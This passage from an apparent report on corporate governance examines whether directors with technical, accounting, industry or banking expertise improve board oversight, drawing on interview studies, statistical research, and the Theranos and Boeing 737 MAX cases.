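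### What an expert can add

The interviews give enough examples to list what technical directors do that their colleagues mostly don't. No researcher sat in on a board meeting, so "observed" in the table means someone described a real case or their own regular practice. "General" means people with board experience said it happens but gave no case, and "inferred" means it follows from the other evidence.

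| What the technical director does | Basis | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which evidence to request | Observed | Expert director and security chief at the same company |
| Follows up an answer | Observed | Expert director |
| Notices what a report omits | General | Executives and consultants |
| Hears staff concerns | General | Consultant |
| Judges disputes between engineers | Inferred | Nobody |
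| Explains the facts to other directors | Observed | Expert director |
| Chooses outside evaluators | Observed | Expert director and security chief at the same company |
| Reads outside evaluators' findings | Inferred | Nobody, though experts warned that non-experts struggle with it |

**Choosing which evidence to request.** In the best-documented case in Lowry and colleagues, a director who was also a working chief information officer thought the board's approach to security lacked structure and proposed an independent review. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the director replied, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The review made a great deal of work for the security chief, who nevertheless called it a "kick in the ass" and one of the better things that had happened to the team. The security chief said that without the review, the company would probably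 never have adopted a maturity model, which rates how well developed each part of its security is.

Any director can propose an independent review, but the security chief thought that proposing this one took expertise as well as persistence. He or she predicted that the other directors would have settled for a general presentation and an assurance that somebody was in charge. At another company, a director without expertise was just as persistent and met regularly with the chief information officer and security chief to discuss security issues in depth. The chief information officer described these meetings as three to four hours of training for the director. The training may help later, but so far it has taken an afternoon of the executives' time without improving the company's security.

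Directors with technical knowledge can follow up on the answers they get. An expert director quoted in Lowry and colleagues' appendix questioned a security chief, whose answers were all about keeping intruders out. The director considered this old-fashioned, because a company should assume that some intruders will get in and have ways to spot them and limit the damage. The board replaced the security chief, which the director doubted it would have known to do without an expert.

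A lay director could have asked the same opening question and found the same answer sensible, since most people think security means keeping intruders out. Only someone who knew the field would have recognized what was wrong with it. But this is one person's account of their own success. The security chief who lost the job might describe it differently, and there is no information on whether the replacement did any better.

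Directors with technical knowledge notice what a report omits. One executive said that an expert looking at a board presentation will think, "I'm not seeing something that I would expect to see". Suppose a security chief reports that 98% of the company's computers have up-to-date protection. A lay director would think that a very good score, but an expert would ask how the company knows how many computers it has, because the figure won't include a forgotten server, which may be the easiest way for an attacker to get in.

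Lay directors can get some of this from a good checklist, such as the one in NACD's *Why Boards Need Collective Cybersecurity Literacy*, by two executives at the security company Rubrik. For example, if management reports that its systems were available 99.99% of the time, directors should ask how long the business would take to recover if an attacker locked those systems tomorrow. Directors can ask this useful question without any technical knowledge. A checklist can cover the usual omissions, but it won't help directors spot one that is specific to their company, or an answer that sounds complete but isn't.

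**Hearing staff concerns.** Security chiefs usually sit at least two levels below the chief executive, often under a chief information officer whose performance they may have to criticise. A consultant told the researchers that when a board has a knowledgeable director, the security chief "has somebody to talk to" and, in the consultant's experience, usually stops reporting directly to the chief information officer. If the security chief who was ordered to flatter the company's performance had known such a director, the board might have heard a less cheerful account. But the study contains no case of this, and an employee who goes around the boss still takes a risk, even if the director understands the problem well.

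Directors with technical knowledge are better able to judge whether a concern brought to the board is right. Suppose the chief information officer says that a new payment system is ready, but the security chief says that nobody has tested it against a determined attacker. Directors without technical knowledge will probably side with whoever is more senior or more confident. A technical director can ask what the existing tests covered, what the missing one might find, and whether it would take two days or two months. The answers may well settle the argument, since a two-day test is worth waiting for even if the chief information officer is probably right. Lowry and colleagues note that security and computing departments often clash, but they report no case of a board hearing both sides, perhaps because management normally settles such disputes before the meeting.

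Directors with technical knowledge can explain the facts to other directors. Lowry and colleagues describe one expert director who holds calls with the company's technology managers between board meetings, then translates the technical language into risks that the rest of the board can discuss. Non-expert directors valued this kind of help, and one called an expert colleague's suggestions "a godsend".

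A director who explains technical matters to the board can easily end up vouching for them. One executive said approvingly that when the security chief leaves the room or looks away, the others can turn to their expert for a "thumbs up". The two Rubrik executives describe almost the same scene as a failure, which they call a "silo of one", in which the expert nods, everyone relaxes, and the board moves on to the next item. *Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, 2026) raises a similar concern about directors appointed for their AI expertise, and adds that the other directors may stop learning about the subject.

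Both descriptions are probably accurate. Directors who hear an explanation can question the expert's reasons, so they should ask more afterwards than directors who get only a thumbs up. The director who couldn't tell an expert colleague's questions from anybody else's also said that everyone on the board could follow them. The questions may have seemed ordinary because the expert was explaining things well.

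Directors with technical knowledge are better able to choose outside evaluators and judge their work. Most of the non-experts in the study said their board could hire consultants to make up for its lack of expertise. Several experts replied that non-experts struggle to decide what the consultants should examine, or to tell whether they examined it well. One security chief steered a board towards a particular kind of audit because the directors "didn't know what they were asking for". That may have been a good choice, but a board that lets an executive choose the audit loses much of the benefit of an outside examiner. The idea for the independent review, by contrast, came from a director who could judge what a useful review would involve.

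The British Post Office scandal provides a detailed case of a board misreading a consultant's report, which the interviews lack. For years the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, relying on data from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. In July 2013 its board received an eight-page interim report on the system from outside investigators, Second Sight. The directors concentrated on criticisms of the investigation rather than on its findings. Two governance experts reviewed the episode for the public inquiry, and The Post Office Project's *Governance?* (2024) quotes their conclusion that the company had no trouble getting specialist advice but did have trouble "knowing what to do with the advice or findings when presented with them". *The Post Office Scandal* (2024), from Britain's Institute of Directors, judged most of the directors ill-equipped to oversee major computing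 projects or legal risks.

A technical director might have understood sooner what the report implied about Horizon, but might not have rescued the board. Management failed to tell the directors plainly that, according to a lawyer, one of the company's expert witnesses had known about bugs and not disclosed them. But the directors did not need to understand software to ask whether innocent people had gone to prison, and the governance experts Dawson and Steward (2024) point out in *Report 2 for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* that the board already had enough information to raise the alarm.

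The British bank TSB is also a mixed case. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and some could not bank online for weeks. According to Computer Weekly, the law firm that investigated found that the board had not taken independent advice on the project as a whole. A technical director might have insisted on it. But the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* reports that the same investigators also faulted the board for not raising "common sense" challenges. A board can lack ordinary scepticism as well as expertise, and adding an engineer will not necessarily fix both.

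### How much weight the interviews can bear

Lowry and colleagues acknowledge that almost everyone in the study had a stake in the answer. Expert directors benefit if boards value expertise, consultants sell their services to boards, and security chiefs would like an ally on the board. Non-expert directors have an interest in keeping their seats. So each group's good opinion of its own contribution isn't very informative.

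The more convincing testimony comes from people who spoke against their interests. The security chief who praised the independent review had to do the extra work and face the weaknesses it exposed. Another executive said that an expert on the board demands more of whoever is presenting, which gives presenters little reason to want one. The five non-experts who said that boards need expertise were in effect admitting a gap in their own qualifications. One security chief, however, warned that expert directors may get too involved and take up the security team's time.

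The sample is also small, with only five expert directors. The researchers found people through snowball sampling, in which existing contacts lead to new ones, and people who recommend each other may well think alike. They stopped when interviews produced no new ideas. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of things happen on boards, but not how often they happen. One director got a security chief replaced, for example, but expert directors might do this regularly or hardly ever.

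More seriously, the study did not measure breaches or losses. It shows that people who understand security think expert directors oversee it better, but not that those directors' companies are safer. Comparing companies is hard because one that has just suffered a breach may appoint an expert in response, and expert directors will then appear to be associated with breaches. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) provides some statistical evidence of a benefit. It found that directors' ties to technology companies were associated with a lower likelihood of breaches in larger Fortune 500 companies, compared with smaller ones. But a seat on a technology company's board is only a rough measure of whether a director can read a security report.

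Cybersecurity may also be unusual, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, by Lowry and her co-authors, suggests that AI raises similar problems. There are good reasons to agree, since AI is new to most directors, they have few settled practices to copy, and experts are scarce. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a finding that 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI-related expertise. The expertise a board needs must also be specific and current. One expert director insisted that even a general background in technology doesn't qualify someone to oversee security, which is "its own discipline", and a non-expert pointed out that someone who was an expert five years ago may not be one today. Both objections apply at least as strongly to AI.

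The people under scrutiny in these interviews were mostly security chiefs, whom a board can replace without much upheaval and who have little influence over who becomes a director. A chief executive has far more power to shape the agenda, the evidence and the board itself. An expert would still help to close the knowledge gap that Lowry and colleagues describe. But while a director mostly needs knowledge to keep questioning a security chief, doing the same with a chief executive also takes nerve, and their study offers little evidence on whether expert directors have more of it than anyone else.

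## Do expert directors improve a board's oversight, and when do they weaken it?

The cybersecurity interviews could not show whether companies with expert directors come to less harm. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing hundreds of companies with such directors to hundreds without. Most of these studies concern accounting and banking, where outcomes are on public record and researchers can identify accountants and bankers from their career histories. Nobody publishes a similar record of misleading product tests, so the evidence on technical directors in the strict sense is indirect.

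### Accountants and restated profits

A company restates its earnings when it admits that the profits it published earlier were wrong. Agrawal and Chadha (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, identified 159 American public companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001, leaving out purely technical restatements. They paired each with a company that had not restated, in the same industry and of similar market value. On average, the restating companies' shares lost 5.6% relative to the market over the three days around the announcement.

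Independent directors held a median of 71% of board seats both at companies that restated their financial statements and at those that did not. Companies with more independent boards were no less likely to restate. But only 18% of the restating companies had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance, compared with 44% of the others.

After allowing for company size and past profitability, Agrawal and Chadha put the probability of restating 0.30 lower for a company with a financial expert on its board. That figure doesn't apply to companies in general, because the sample was designed so that half of its companies had restated. Suppose one of two otherwise similar companies restated. If neither has a financial expert, there is a 50% chance that it was the first. If only the first has an expert, that chance falls to 20%. Those odds, four to one against, imply that a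 company with an expert was roughly a quarter as likely to restate as a similar company without one.

Restating companies were also less likely to have their own chief financial officer on the audit committee (2%, against 10% of other companies). This hints that a well-informed insider can help by passing on information, but the association faded when the researchers controlled for several board features at once.

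Agrawal and Chadha considered whether an expert could weaken oversight through what they called "complacence". Colleagues might relax because an accountant is on the committee, while the accountant has too little time to check anything. The restatements showed no sign of this.

### Directors who know the industry

An accountant can check the accounts of almost any company, so a director who has worked in the company's own industry is a closer match for a technical director. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015) studied such directors at S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2007, excluding banks and utilities. They classified independent directors as industry experts if they had been directors or executives at another company in the same broad industry. About a quarter of the independent directors met this definition.

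Wang and colleagues thought that industry expertise could either strengthen or weaken a director's oversight. A director who knows the industry may understand more of what management says, but may also go easier on the managers because they have friends in common or because the director sympathises with their difficulties.

The study's main measure was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it took in, and they are abnormal when its ordinary business doesn't explain them. Large abnormal accruals in either direction can mean that managers have been manipulating the figures. In this sample they averaged 5% of a company's assets. Raising the share of industry experts on the audit committee from zero to 40%, or about two members of a typical committee, was associated with abnormal accruals 1.3 percentage points lower, a quarter of the average.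 It was also associated with a 1.6-point lower chance that the company deliberately misreported its profits in a given year, against an average of 8.4%, although this result was statistically weaker.

The share of industry experts on the whole board made no clear difference to accruals. It seems to matter that the expert sits on the committee that sees the accounts.

Wang and colleagues also asked which kinds of experience matter. The table compares an audit committee whose members all have the given experience with one where no member has it.

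| Industry experience | Difference in abnormal accruals (% of assets) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Within the past ten years | −2.4 | Yes |
| Only more than ten years ago | −0.5 | No |
| As an executive | −3.6 | Yes |
| Only as an outside director | −2.4 | No |
| In an accounting or finance post | −3.9 | Yes |
| Only in other posts | −1.9 | Yes |

Old experience seems to help little on the first measure, which agrees with the non-expert director who remarked that someone who was an expert five years ago may not be one today. But it did matter on a second measure, an estimate of each company's risk of serious misstatement. The contrast between executives and outside directors is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks, because two effects of similar size can differ in statistical significance when one is measured less precisely.

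The same problem undermines the study's result on dismissals, which bears directly on whether experts help a board to act. Wang and colleagues report that poor results led to the chief executive's dismissal only where the board had many industry experts, but their sample had only 70 forced departures. The estimated link between poor results and dismissal was nearly as strong at companies with few experts (1.9) as at those with many (2.1), and the larger estimate barely met the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

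Data on chief executives' pay provide firmer evidence. One set of estimates implies that having one more industry expert on a four-member compensation committee was associated with about 6% lower pay for the chief executive. The cybersecurity interviews revealed little about whether expert directors are willing to displease a chief executive, but the lower pay is at least a sign that some are.

Masulis, Ruzzier and colleagues (2012), in *Do Independent Expert Directors Matter?*, applied the same definition to the larger S&P 1500 from 2000 to 2008. They quote the investor Warren Buffett, who had sat on 19 boards and thought most of the independent directors he met "simply did not know enough about the business". Companies with a higher proportion of industry experts restated their earnings less often, tied the chief executive's pay and job security more closely to results, and produced more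 patents. Investors also valued these companies more highly relative to their assets. Independent directors without industry experience were not significantly associated with a company's value.

The association with value appeared only at companies that reported spending on research and development. If it reflects a real effect, directors who know the industry are most useful where the business is hardest for an outsider to understand, as supporters of technical directors would expect.

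### An expert whom managers can ignore

Masulis and colleagues found that industry experts were linked to fewer restatements mainly at companies with less entrenched chief executives. They suggest that experts may be less willing to challenge a chief executive who is hard to remove.

In *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013) found that financial expertise on the audit committee reduced accounting irregularities only when the committee also had high status relative to management. They measured committee members' status by the number of other boards they sat on and whether they had attended an elite university, and compared it with the status of the company's managers. Irregularities were deliberate misstatements that led to settled lawsuits or government action. High status was associated with a yearly chance of an irregularity that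 was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 2.8%.

They found no such pattern for restatements caused by honest errors. This fits the earlier point that the threat of being caught deters lies but not sincere mistakes.

An expert director also seems to need some status. From 2001 to 2008, as regulators pressed companies to find financial experts, audit committees gained expertise but lost status relative to management. A board that recruits an engineer straight from a laboratory could likewise gain expertise and lose status. The measure of status should be read with caution, though, because a director who sits on many boards has more status but less time.

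### Companies choose their directors

No one assigns directors to companies at random, and this weakens all of these findings. Suppose that experts have no effect on accounting. Of 1,000 companies, half are careful, and 2% of these restate their earnings. The other half are careless, and 8% of these restate. Careful companies appoint experts more often, so 60% have one, compared with 30% of careless companies.

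| | Careful companies | Careless companies | All companies | Share that restate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an expert | 300 (6 restate) | 150 (12 restate) | 450 (18 restate) | 4.0% |
| Without an expert | 200 (4 restate) | 350 (28 restate) | 550 (32 restate) | 5.8% |

A researcher who could not see which companies were careful would conclude that experts cut restatements by almost a third.

Powerful chief executives probably keep some experts off their boards. Masulis and colleagues found that companies with powerful chief executives have fewer industry experts on their boards, so the absence of an expert may be a symptom of weak oversight as well as a cause. Directors also choose which boards to serve on. An accountant is better placed than most people to notice trouble in a company's books, and may decline the seat or resign. *More than solely reactive*, a study of departures from audit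 committees, found that misstatements can prompt directors to leave before the public learns of the problem. Problems can also bring experts onto a board, as when a company appoints a security expert after a breach.

Researchers have ways of reducing the problem, but none is decisive. Agrawal and Chadha checked whether well-run companies were the ones that hired financial experts, and found that past profitability was almost unrelated to hiring them. Profitability is an imperfect test, though, because a profitable company can still be careless with its accounts. Badolato and colleagues examined departures from audit committees and found no sign that high-status directors fled before or after an irregularity.

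Wang and colleagues went further by comparing each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any trait that stays the same, such as a long-standing culture of caution. This does not remove the effect of a change in attitude, which might lead a company to replace its finance chief and recruit an industry expert in the same year. They therefore also used the number of nearby companies in related but different lines of business, which makes it easier to find directors with industry expertise but should not otherwise affect a company's accounts.

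The number of neighbours only weakly predicted how many experts a company had, and the resulting estimate of the experts' effect on accruals was about five times the ordinary one. Estimates based on a weak predictor are erratic, so this correction adds little confidence. The case that financial and industry experts improve the accounts rests mainly on several imperfect studies with similar findings.

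### When the experts are bankers

Studies of bankers on boards mostly suggest the opposite, and divided loyalties explain some of the trouble. *The Impact of Boards with Financial Expertise on Corporate Policies* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2005) used data on the boards of Forbes 500 companies from 1988 to 2001. The published version, *Financial expertise of directors* (2008), reports that companies raised more outside funding after commercial bankers joined their boards. The extra money went to companies with good credit but poor investment opportunities. Such companies are attractive to banks because they will repay the loan, but their shareholders gain little from borrowed money the company can't use well. Much of the new lending came through the director's own bank, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. Companies with investment bankers on the board issued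 larger bonds and made worse acquisitions.

These bankers knew finance well, but their advice seems to have served lenders because they were lenders themselves. A director whose bank does business with the company may not be independent. The study is therefore stronger evidence for requiring independence than for avoiding expertise.

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 is a harder test because the experts were independent. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, examined American banks and similar institutions with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008. They defined financial experts as people who worked in finance, invested professionally or taught business subjects at a university. About a quarter of the institutions had no independent financial expert on the board, and many commentators blamed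 the crisis on this lack of expertise.

By contrast, Minton and colleagues found that in the years before the crisis, banks with a higher proportion of financial experts among their independent directors took more risk, as judged by their share prices. Among large banks, they also held less capital to absorb losses. Their shares did better in 2006 and worse during the crisis. For the full sample, the link with crisis performance disappeared when the researchers accounted for each bank's lending and funding, but it persisted among the large banks.

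The experts may have understood the risks well. A bank's shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, while the government, which insures deposits and may rescue a large bank, bears part of the loss when it fails. Minton and colleagues (2011) suggest that experts who understand this will favour more risk on the shareholders' behalf, which would mean they did their job, but at the public's expense. Minton and colleagues also suggest that familiarity with complicated financial products made the experts too comfortable with them, in which case they did their job badly.

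Selection is a problem here too, since a bank that wants to take risks may look for directors who agree. Minton and colleagues warned about this in 2010. In a later version of their paper, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking and Performance* (2012), they reject one form of this explanation, that a powerful chief executive picks compliant experts to approve a strategy already chosen. They also mention a study by Fernandes and Fich that measured expertise as years of banking experience and reached very different results. But Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found the same general pattern as Minton and colleagues at 200 German cooperative banks, where more financial expertise went with more risk and no better performance.

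*When experts become liabilities*, by Almandoz and Tilcsik, shows that the effect of expertise on a board depends on the circumstances. They followed 1,307 American community banks from 1996 to 2012, and counted directors as experts if their careers had been mainly in banking. In *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016), they report no clear relationship overall between the share of bankers on a board and the bank's survival. But among banks facing a lot of uncertainty, those with a higher share of bankers were more likely to fail. A bank counted as facing uncertainty if it was growing fast, lending in unusual markets or competing hard with its neighbours.

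### Habit, confidence and deference

Almandoz and Tilcsik also drew on interviews with 73 bank chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants to work out what goes wrong. They argue that long experience leaves people with fixed habits of thought. A banker who has made construction loans for twenty years judges them very well under ordinary conditions, but may be slow to notice when conditions change. Interviewees described the "baggage" that bankers bring from earlier jobs.

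Experts are also prone to overconfidence, especially around other experts. The researchers found a strong belief among expert directors that "almost every deal is doable". One chief executive said bankers on a board tend to pursue loans a little more than people from other professions, who are more cautious. Colleagues' high expectations can make this worse. According to IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016), an account of the study from Almandoz's business school, experts may hide gaps in their knowledge to avoid disappointing their colleagues, and the board then decides hastily with a poor sense of the risks.

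Other directors could in principle slow the experts down, but some chief executives reported that directors were less willing to challenge each other on boards full of bankers. Everyone on those boards respected everyone else's ego, and "they won't really call each other out". People felt free to raise what they disliked when a board had few bankers, because they wouldn't be offending an expert.

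Legal scholars call this last problem authority bias, which *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) defines as the tendency to overvalue the opinions of people we see as having greater authority. It arises when directors doubt their own grasp of a subject and believe that someone else in the room understands it much better. Almost any lay board is in this position when it discusses a technical matter. People interviewed for the paper raised the problem unprompted, usually when discussing cybersecurity, where it resembles the "silo of one" described earlier.

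Shapira and Nili's best-known example is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud that its board had failed to detect. The board had financial knowledge, and an accounting professor chaired its audit committee. Shapira and Nili cite management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who thought the financial sophistication of many directors had encouraged the rest to defer to them.

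This is a plausible reading of one disaster, made with hindsight. Enron's managers worked hard to mislead everybody, so it is hard to tell deference from ordinary deception. Badolato and colleagues quote the head of another company's audit committee, who said that detecting fraud was "totally beyond the competency of any audit committee member". Enron at least shows that a board can have the right expert in the right position and still miss a fraud. It was hardly unique, since nearly one in five of the companies that restated in Agrawal and Chadha's sample had an independent financial expert.

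Deferring to an expert leaves a board worse off than it was without one only if the expert catches fewer false claims than the other directors did. Suppose that an alert lay board catches 30% of false claims and an expert catches 60%. If both keep looking, and the expert is as likely to catch the claims the lay directors miss as any others, together they catch 72%. If the lay directors stop looking because the expert is there, the board catches 60%, which is still twice what it caught before. But an expert whose knowledge is out of date might catch only 20%, and a board that deferred to that expert would do worse than before.

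The accounting and banking studies may disagree because deferring to an expert is much riskier when the expert's experience no longer applies. An accountant on an audit committee applies rules that change slowly, so other directors risk little by deferring. A banker on the board of a bank that is growing fast in an unfamiliar market may be relying on outdated experience.

Shapira and Nili consider a related defence of expert directors, which is that lay directors will defer to somebody anyway, and should defer to a fellow director rather than an executive. They doubt it because people trust a fellow director more readily than an executive and may therefore defer more. But the defence has some force when the board is assessing a chief executive's claims about their own product, because deferring to the chief executive would leave those claims unchecked.

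### One expert or a board full of them

Agrawal and Chadha compared companies with no financial expert to companies with at least one. Almandoz and Tilcsik mainly compared bank boards with some bankers to bank boards with many, since most boards in their study had at least two among about ten directors. The two studies are therefore compatible. A board may gain a great deal from its first expert or two and still be harmed by a fifth or sixth in uncertain times. Almandoz and Tilcsik do not recommend keeping bankers off bank boards.

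Adding experts with the same background brings a board little new knowledge. If one expert catches 60% of false claims, a second whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would raise the figure to 84%. But if the second learned the same trade in the same years and overlooks the same things, the figure stays close to 60%. Each added expert also takes a seat from somebody who might have asked the naive question. More experts can also mean more false alarms. If each expert wrongly objects to 10% of sound proposals, at least one of two who err independently will object to 19%.

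The number of experts also affects whom they have to persuade. On a board of ten, two bankers must explain themselves to eight non-bankers, who often demand a fuller explanation, according to Almandoz and Tilcsik's interviewees. Six bankers can carry a vote without convincing anyone else.

Yet authority bias is most obviously a danger when a board has only one expert, because no other director can contradict them. This is an argument for having two technical directors with different backgrounds, for example one who has built such systems and one who has tested or attacked them. When the two disagree, the other directors learn that the question is open and can compare the arguments. Hambrick and colleagues also expected two well-qualified monitors to do better than one, but mainly because they could support each other.

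A small company may struggle to find even one expert director. Shapira and Nili worry that pressure to add specialists will lead boards to accept people who have the right knowledge but little time, or little interest in anything else. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Motivations and Thinking Style* also describes how directors with highly specialised knowledge, including AI experts, may stay quiet about other subjects unless invited to speak. Their silence is a real loss on a board of ten that votes on everything from acquisitions to pensions. Companies can also add seats for experts instead of replacing existing directors, but each member of a larger board has less reason to prepare.

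### From accounts and loans to engineering and AI

None of these studies tested whether directors could read primary technical evidence. They counted accounting qualifications and past jobs, so a former vice president of a chemicals company qualified as an industry expert whether he or she had run the laboratory or the sales force. If such a rough measure still shows a benefit, the benefit from directors who understand the evidence may be larger. But the measured benefit may instead come from something other than expertise, such as contacts in the industry.

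Accounting is probably the most favourable case for expert directors. Accountants share a detailed set of rules, and companies publish their figures on a fixed timetable. Serious errors tend to come out, so Agrawal and Chadha could count them. Some branches of engineering are similar. An aeronautical engineer on an aircraft maker's board can ask whether a part passed an established test, and most of the profession would agree on what a pass means. Tests of advanced AI models are newer, and experts still disagree about what they show. An AI researcher on a board will therefore sometimes be applying past experience to something unfamiliar, as Almandoz and Tilcsik's bankers were.

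Other findings are more encouraging for AI companies. Masulis and colleagues found that industry experts were associated with higher value at companies that do research. Wang and colleagues found clear effects on accruals only at companies with unusually volatile share prices, which they treat as a sign that outsiders know little about the company. They also found these effects only in industries whose companies are similar enough that experience at one applies at another. A researcher who has trained large models at one AI company could probably make sense of test results at another. A general technology executive might not be able to, and the evidence on stale experience suggests that a researcher who left the field a decade ago might not either.

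The banking results also suggest that expertise may not be enough when a board checks claims about risk. If Minton and colleagues' first explanation is right, the experts on bank boards read the risks correctly and accepted them because shareholders stood to gain while others would bear much of the loss. A director who fully understands an AI system might reason the same way about releasing it. Technical knowledge helps directors estimate the size of a risk, but not decide how much weight to give to people outside the company. So it makes sense that Mowshowitz asks for both a director with technical expertise and one who would press the concern about existential risk.

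Researchers will need time to gather direct evidence on AI experts, since Almandoz and Tilcsik needed 17 years of bank records. They will also need a better way to identify those experts. Many companies now publish skills matrices, tables in which they tick each director's areas of expertise. Shapira and Nili found these at 14% of the large and small companies they examined in 2016 and at 66% in 2022. But companies define expertise differently, and some list different skills for the same person. A member of one nominating committee told Shapira and Nili that "everybody's checking every box". The matrices are therefore better evidence of how companies describe their directors than of what the directors know.

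## How did the boards of Theranos, Boeing and OceanGate handle technical claims?

Researchers who compare hundreds of companies can record directors' past jobs, but they rarely see what a board heard or asked. Prosecutors, shareholders' lawyers and accident investigators can demand documents and testimony, and they learned a good deal about what the directors of Theranos, Boeing and OceanGate knew. The chief executives of all three companies vouched for products that did not work as described, and the failures at Boeing and OceanGate killed people.

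### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company, in 2003, when she was 19. In 2013 it began testing the public at Walgreens pharmacies. Holmes claimed the company's own machines could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, Theranos used its own analyser for only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it sold. It ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had altered to accept tiny samples. The journalist John Carreyrou exposed the company in the Wall Street Journal in October 2015, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

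Theranos's claim about its fingertip blood tests was relatively easy to check. Someone who knew laboratories would have asked which machine produced each result and how the fingertip results compared with those from ordinary blood samples from the same patients.

By mid-2014 the Theranos board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defense secretary, William Perry, a former senator, a retired admiral and a retired Marine general, James Mattis. Some members had scientific training. Perry was a mathematician who had founded an electronics company, Bill Frist had been a transplant surgeon before he led the US Senate, and William Foege was an epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control. Any of the three could probably have followed a study comparing two blood tests. But none had made a career in laboratory medicine, and a surgeon can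 mostly use test results without knowing how the laboratory produced them.

James Mattis testified at Elizabeth Holmes's trial in 2021 that he had joined the Theranos board in 2013, invested about $85,000 of his own money, and believed the company ran its tests on its own machines. After the press reports, he told the jury, "I didn't know what to believe about Theranos anymore". His investment gave him a financial reason to want the truth, but incentives do little for directors who think they are already well informed, as Lowry and colleagues inferred about cybersecurity.

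One director did hear the truth from an employee. Shultz's grandson Tyler, a biology graduate, worked at Theranos and saw its devices fail quality checks. In 2014 he complained to Holmes, resigned after a scornful reply from her deputy, and told his grandfather what he had seen. Shultz believed Holmes. Very few junior employees can reach a director so easily, and it made no difference, because Shultz had no way to judge the dispute except by deciding whom to trust. He chose the founder he admired over a grandson in his first job. (He later said publicly that Tyler had made him proud.)

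Shane Weber, a diagnostics scientist at the drug company Pfizer, had the training to question Theranos's claims. In 2008 he read a report that Theranos had written about its system, sent the company technical questions, found the answers evasive and advised Pfizer against working with it. Holmes later sent Walgreens a version of the report with Pfizer's logo on it, and she admitted at her trial that she had added the logo. A director who saw that version could have discovered the deception by calling Pfizer, even without scientific training.

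By then, the directors could do little with what they learned. In late 2013 Holmes arranged for each of her shares to carry 100 votes, which gave her more than 99% of the total, according to Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018). Shultz later testified that the board never took votes because there was no point. A technical director could still have tried to persuade Holmes, resigned or gone to a regulator. Resigning might have worked well, since the company depended on its directors' reputations to attract investors and partners.

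### The director who asked to see the contracts

An earlier Theranos board had more power over Holmes and included a member with a technical background. Avie Tevanian, who had run software engineering at Apple, joined in 2006. Carreyrou interviewed him for *Bad Blood*, and he gave a similar account in *The Dropout*, a 2019 ABC News podcast.

Holmes showed the board large revenue forecasts based on deals with drug companies. When the revenue didn't arrive, Tevanian asked to see the contracts, and Holmes said the lawyers were reviewing them. The device kept falling behind schedule, and the explanation for the delays kept changing. Tevanian, who had brought complicated products to market himself, did not think this was normal. He took his worries to the chairman, Donald Lucas, a veteran investor who was devoted to Holmes. Lucas suggested that Tevanian resign, and he did in late 2007.

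When Tevanian later wanted to buy some shares that a departing co-founder was selling, the company's lawyer made accusations against him and threatened to sue. He gave up on buying the shares and wrote to Lucas that the other directors deserved to know they risked retribution if they didn't go along with Holmes.

Tevanian's expertise was in software, and he did not discover that the blood tests were unreliable. A careful banker could have asked to see the same contracts. His experience seems to have helped mainly by making him less willing to accept the excuses. Still, his departure took only a sympathetic chairman and one awkward conversation, with no board vote, which shows how easily a chief executive can get rid of a technical director who has no allies.

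The same board did have a scientist whose field was much closer to the product. Channing Robertson, a professor of chemical engineering at Stanford, had taught Holmes and was one of her strongest supporters, and the company paid him as an adviser. His expertise reassured investors and fellow directors who wondered about the science, which helped Holmes avoid questions.

A few months after Tevanian left, two executives warned another director that the revenue forecasts had no basis. In March 2008 the board decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but when the directors called her in to tell her, she talked them out of it over about two hours. She soon fired both executives. If Tevanian had still been on the board, he would have had one vote and a folder of documents, and he might well have persuaded the other directors to hold firm. But Holmes was very persuasive, and he might still have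 lost the argument.

### Boeing

Boeing made a claim about risk, that the 737 MAX was safe. The plane had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

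Boeing's directors knew their industry much better than Theranos's knew theirs. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and board chairman, was an aerospace engineer. Among the outside directors, David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. Both could have understood an explanation of what MCAS did and why its reliance on one sensor mattered, though neither was a specialist in flight controls.

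Pension funds that owned Boeing shares obtained the board's minutes and emails and sued the directors under the Caremark duty, which in Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up and heed a system for monitoring risk. In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let the main claims proceed. In her account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The board did not regularly set aside time for safety, and management had no standing instruction to tell directors about safety problems. Employees' safety complaints reached management but not the board. Management mentioned safety to the board mostly in passing, in reports about production and sales.

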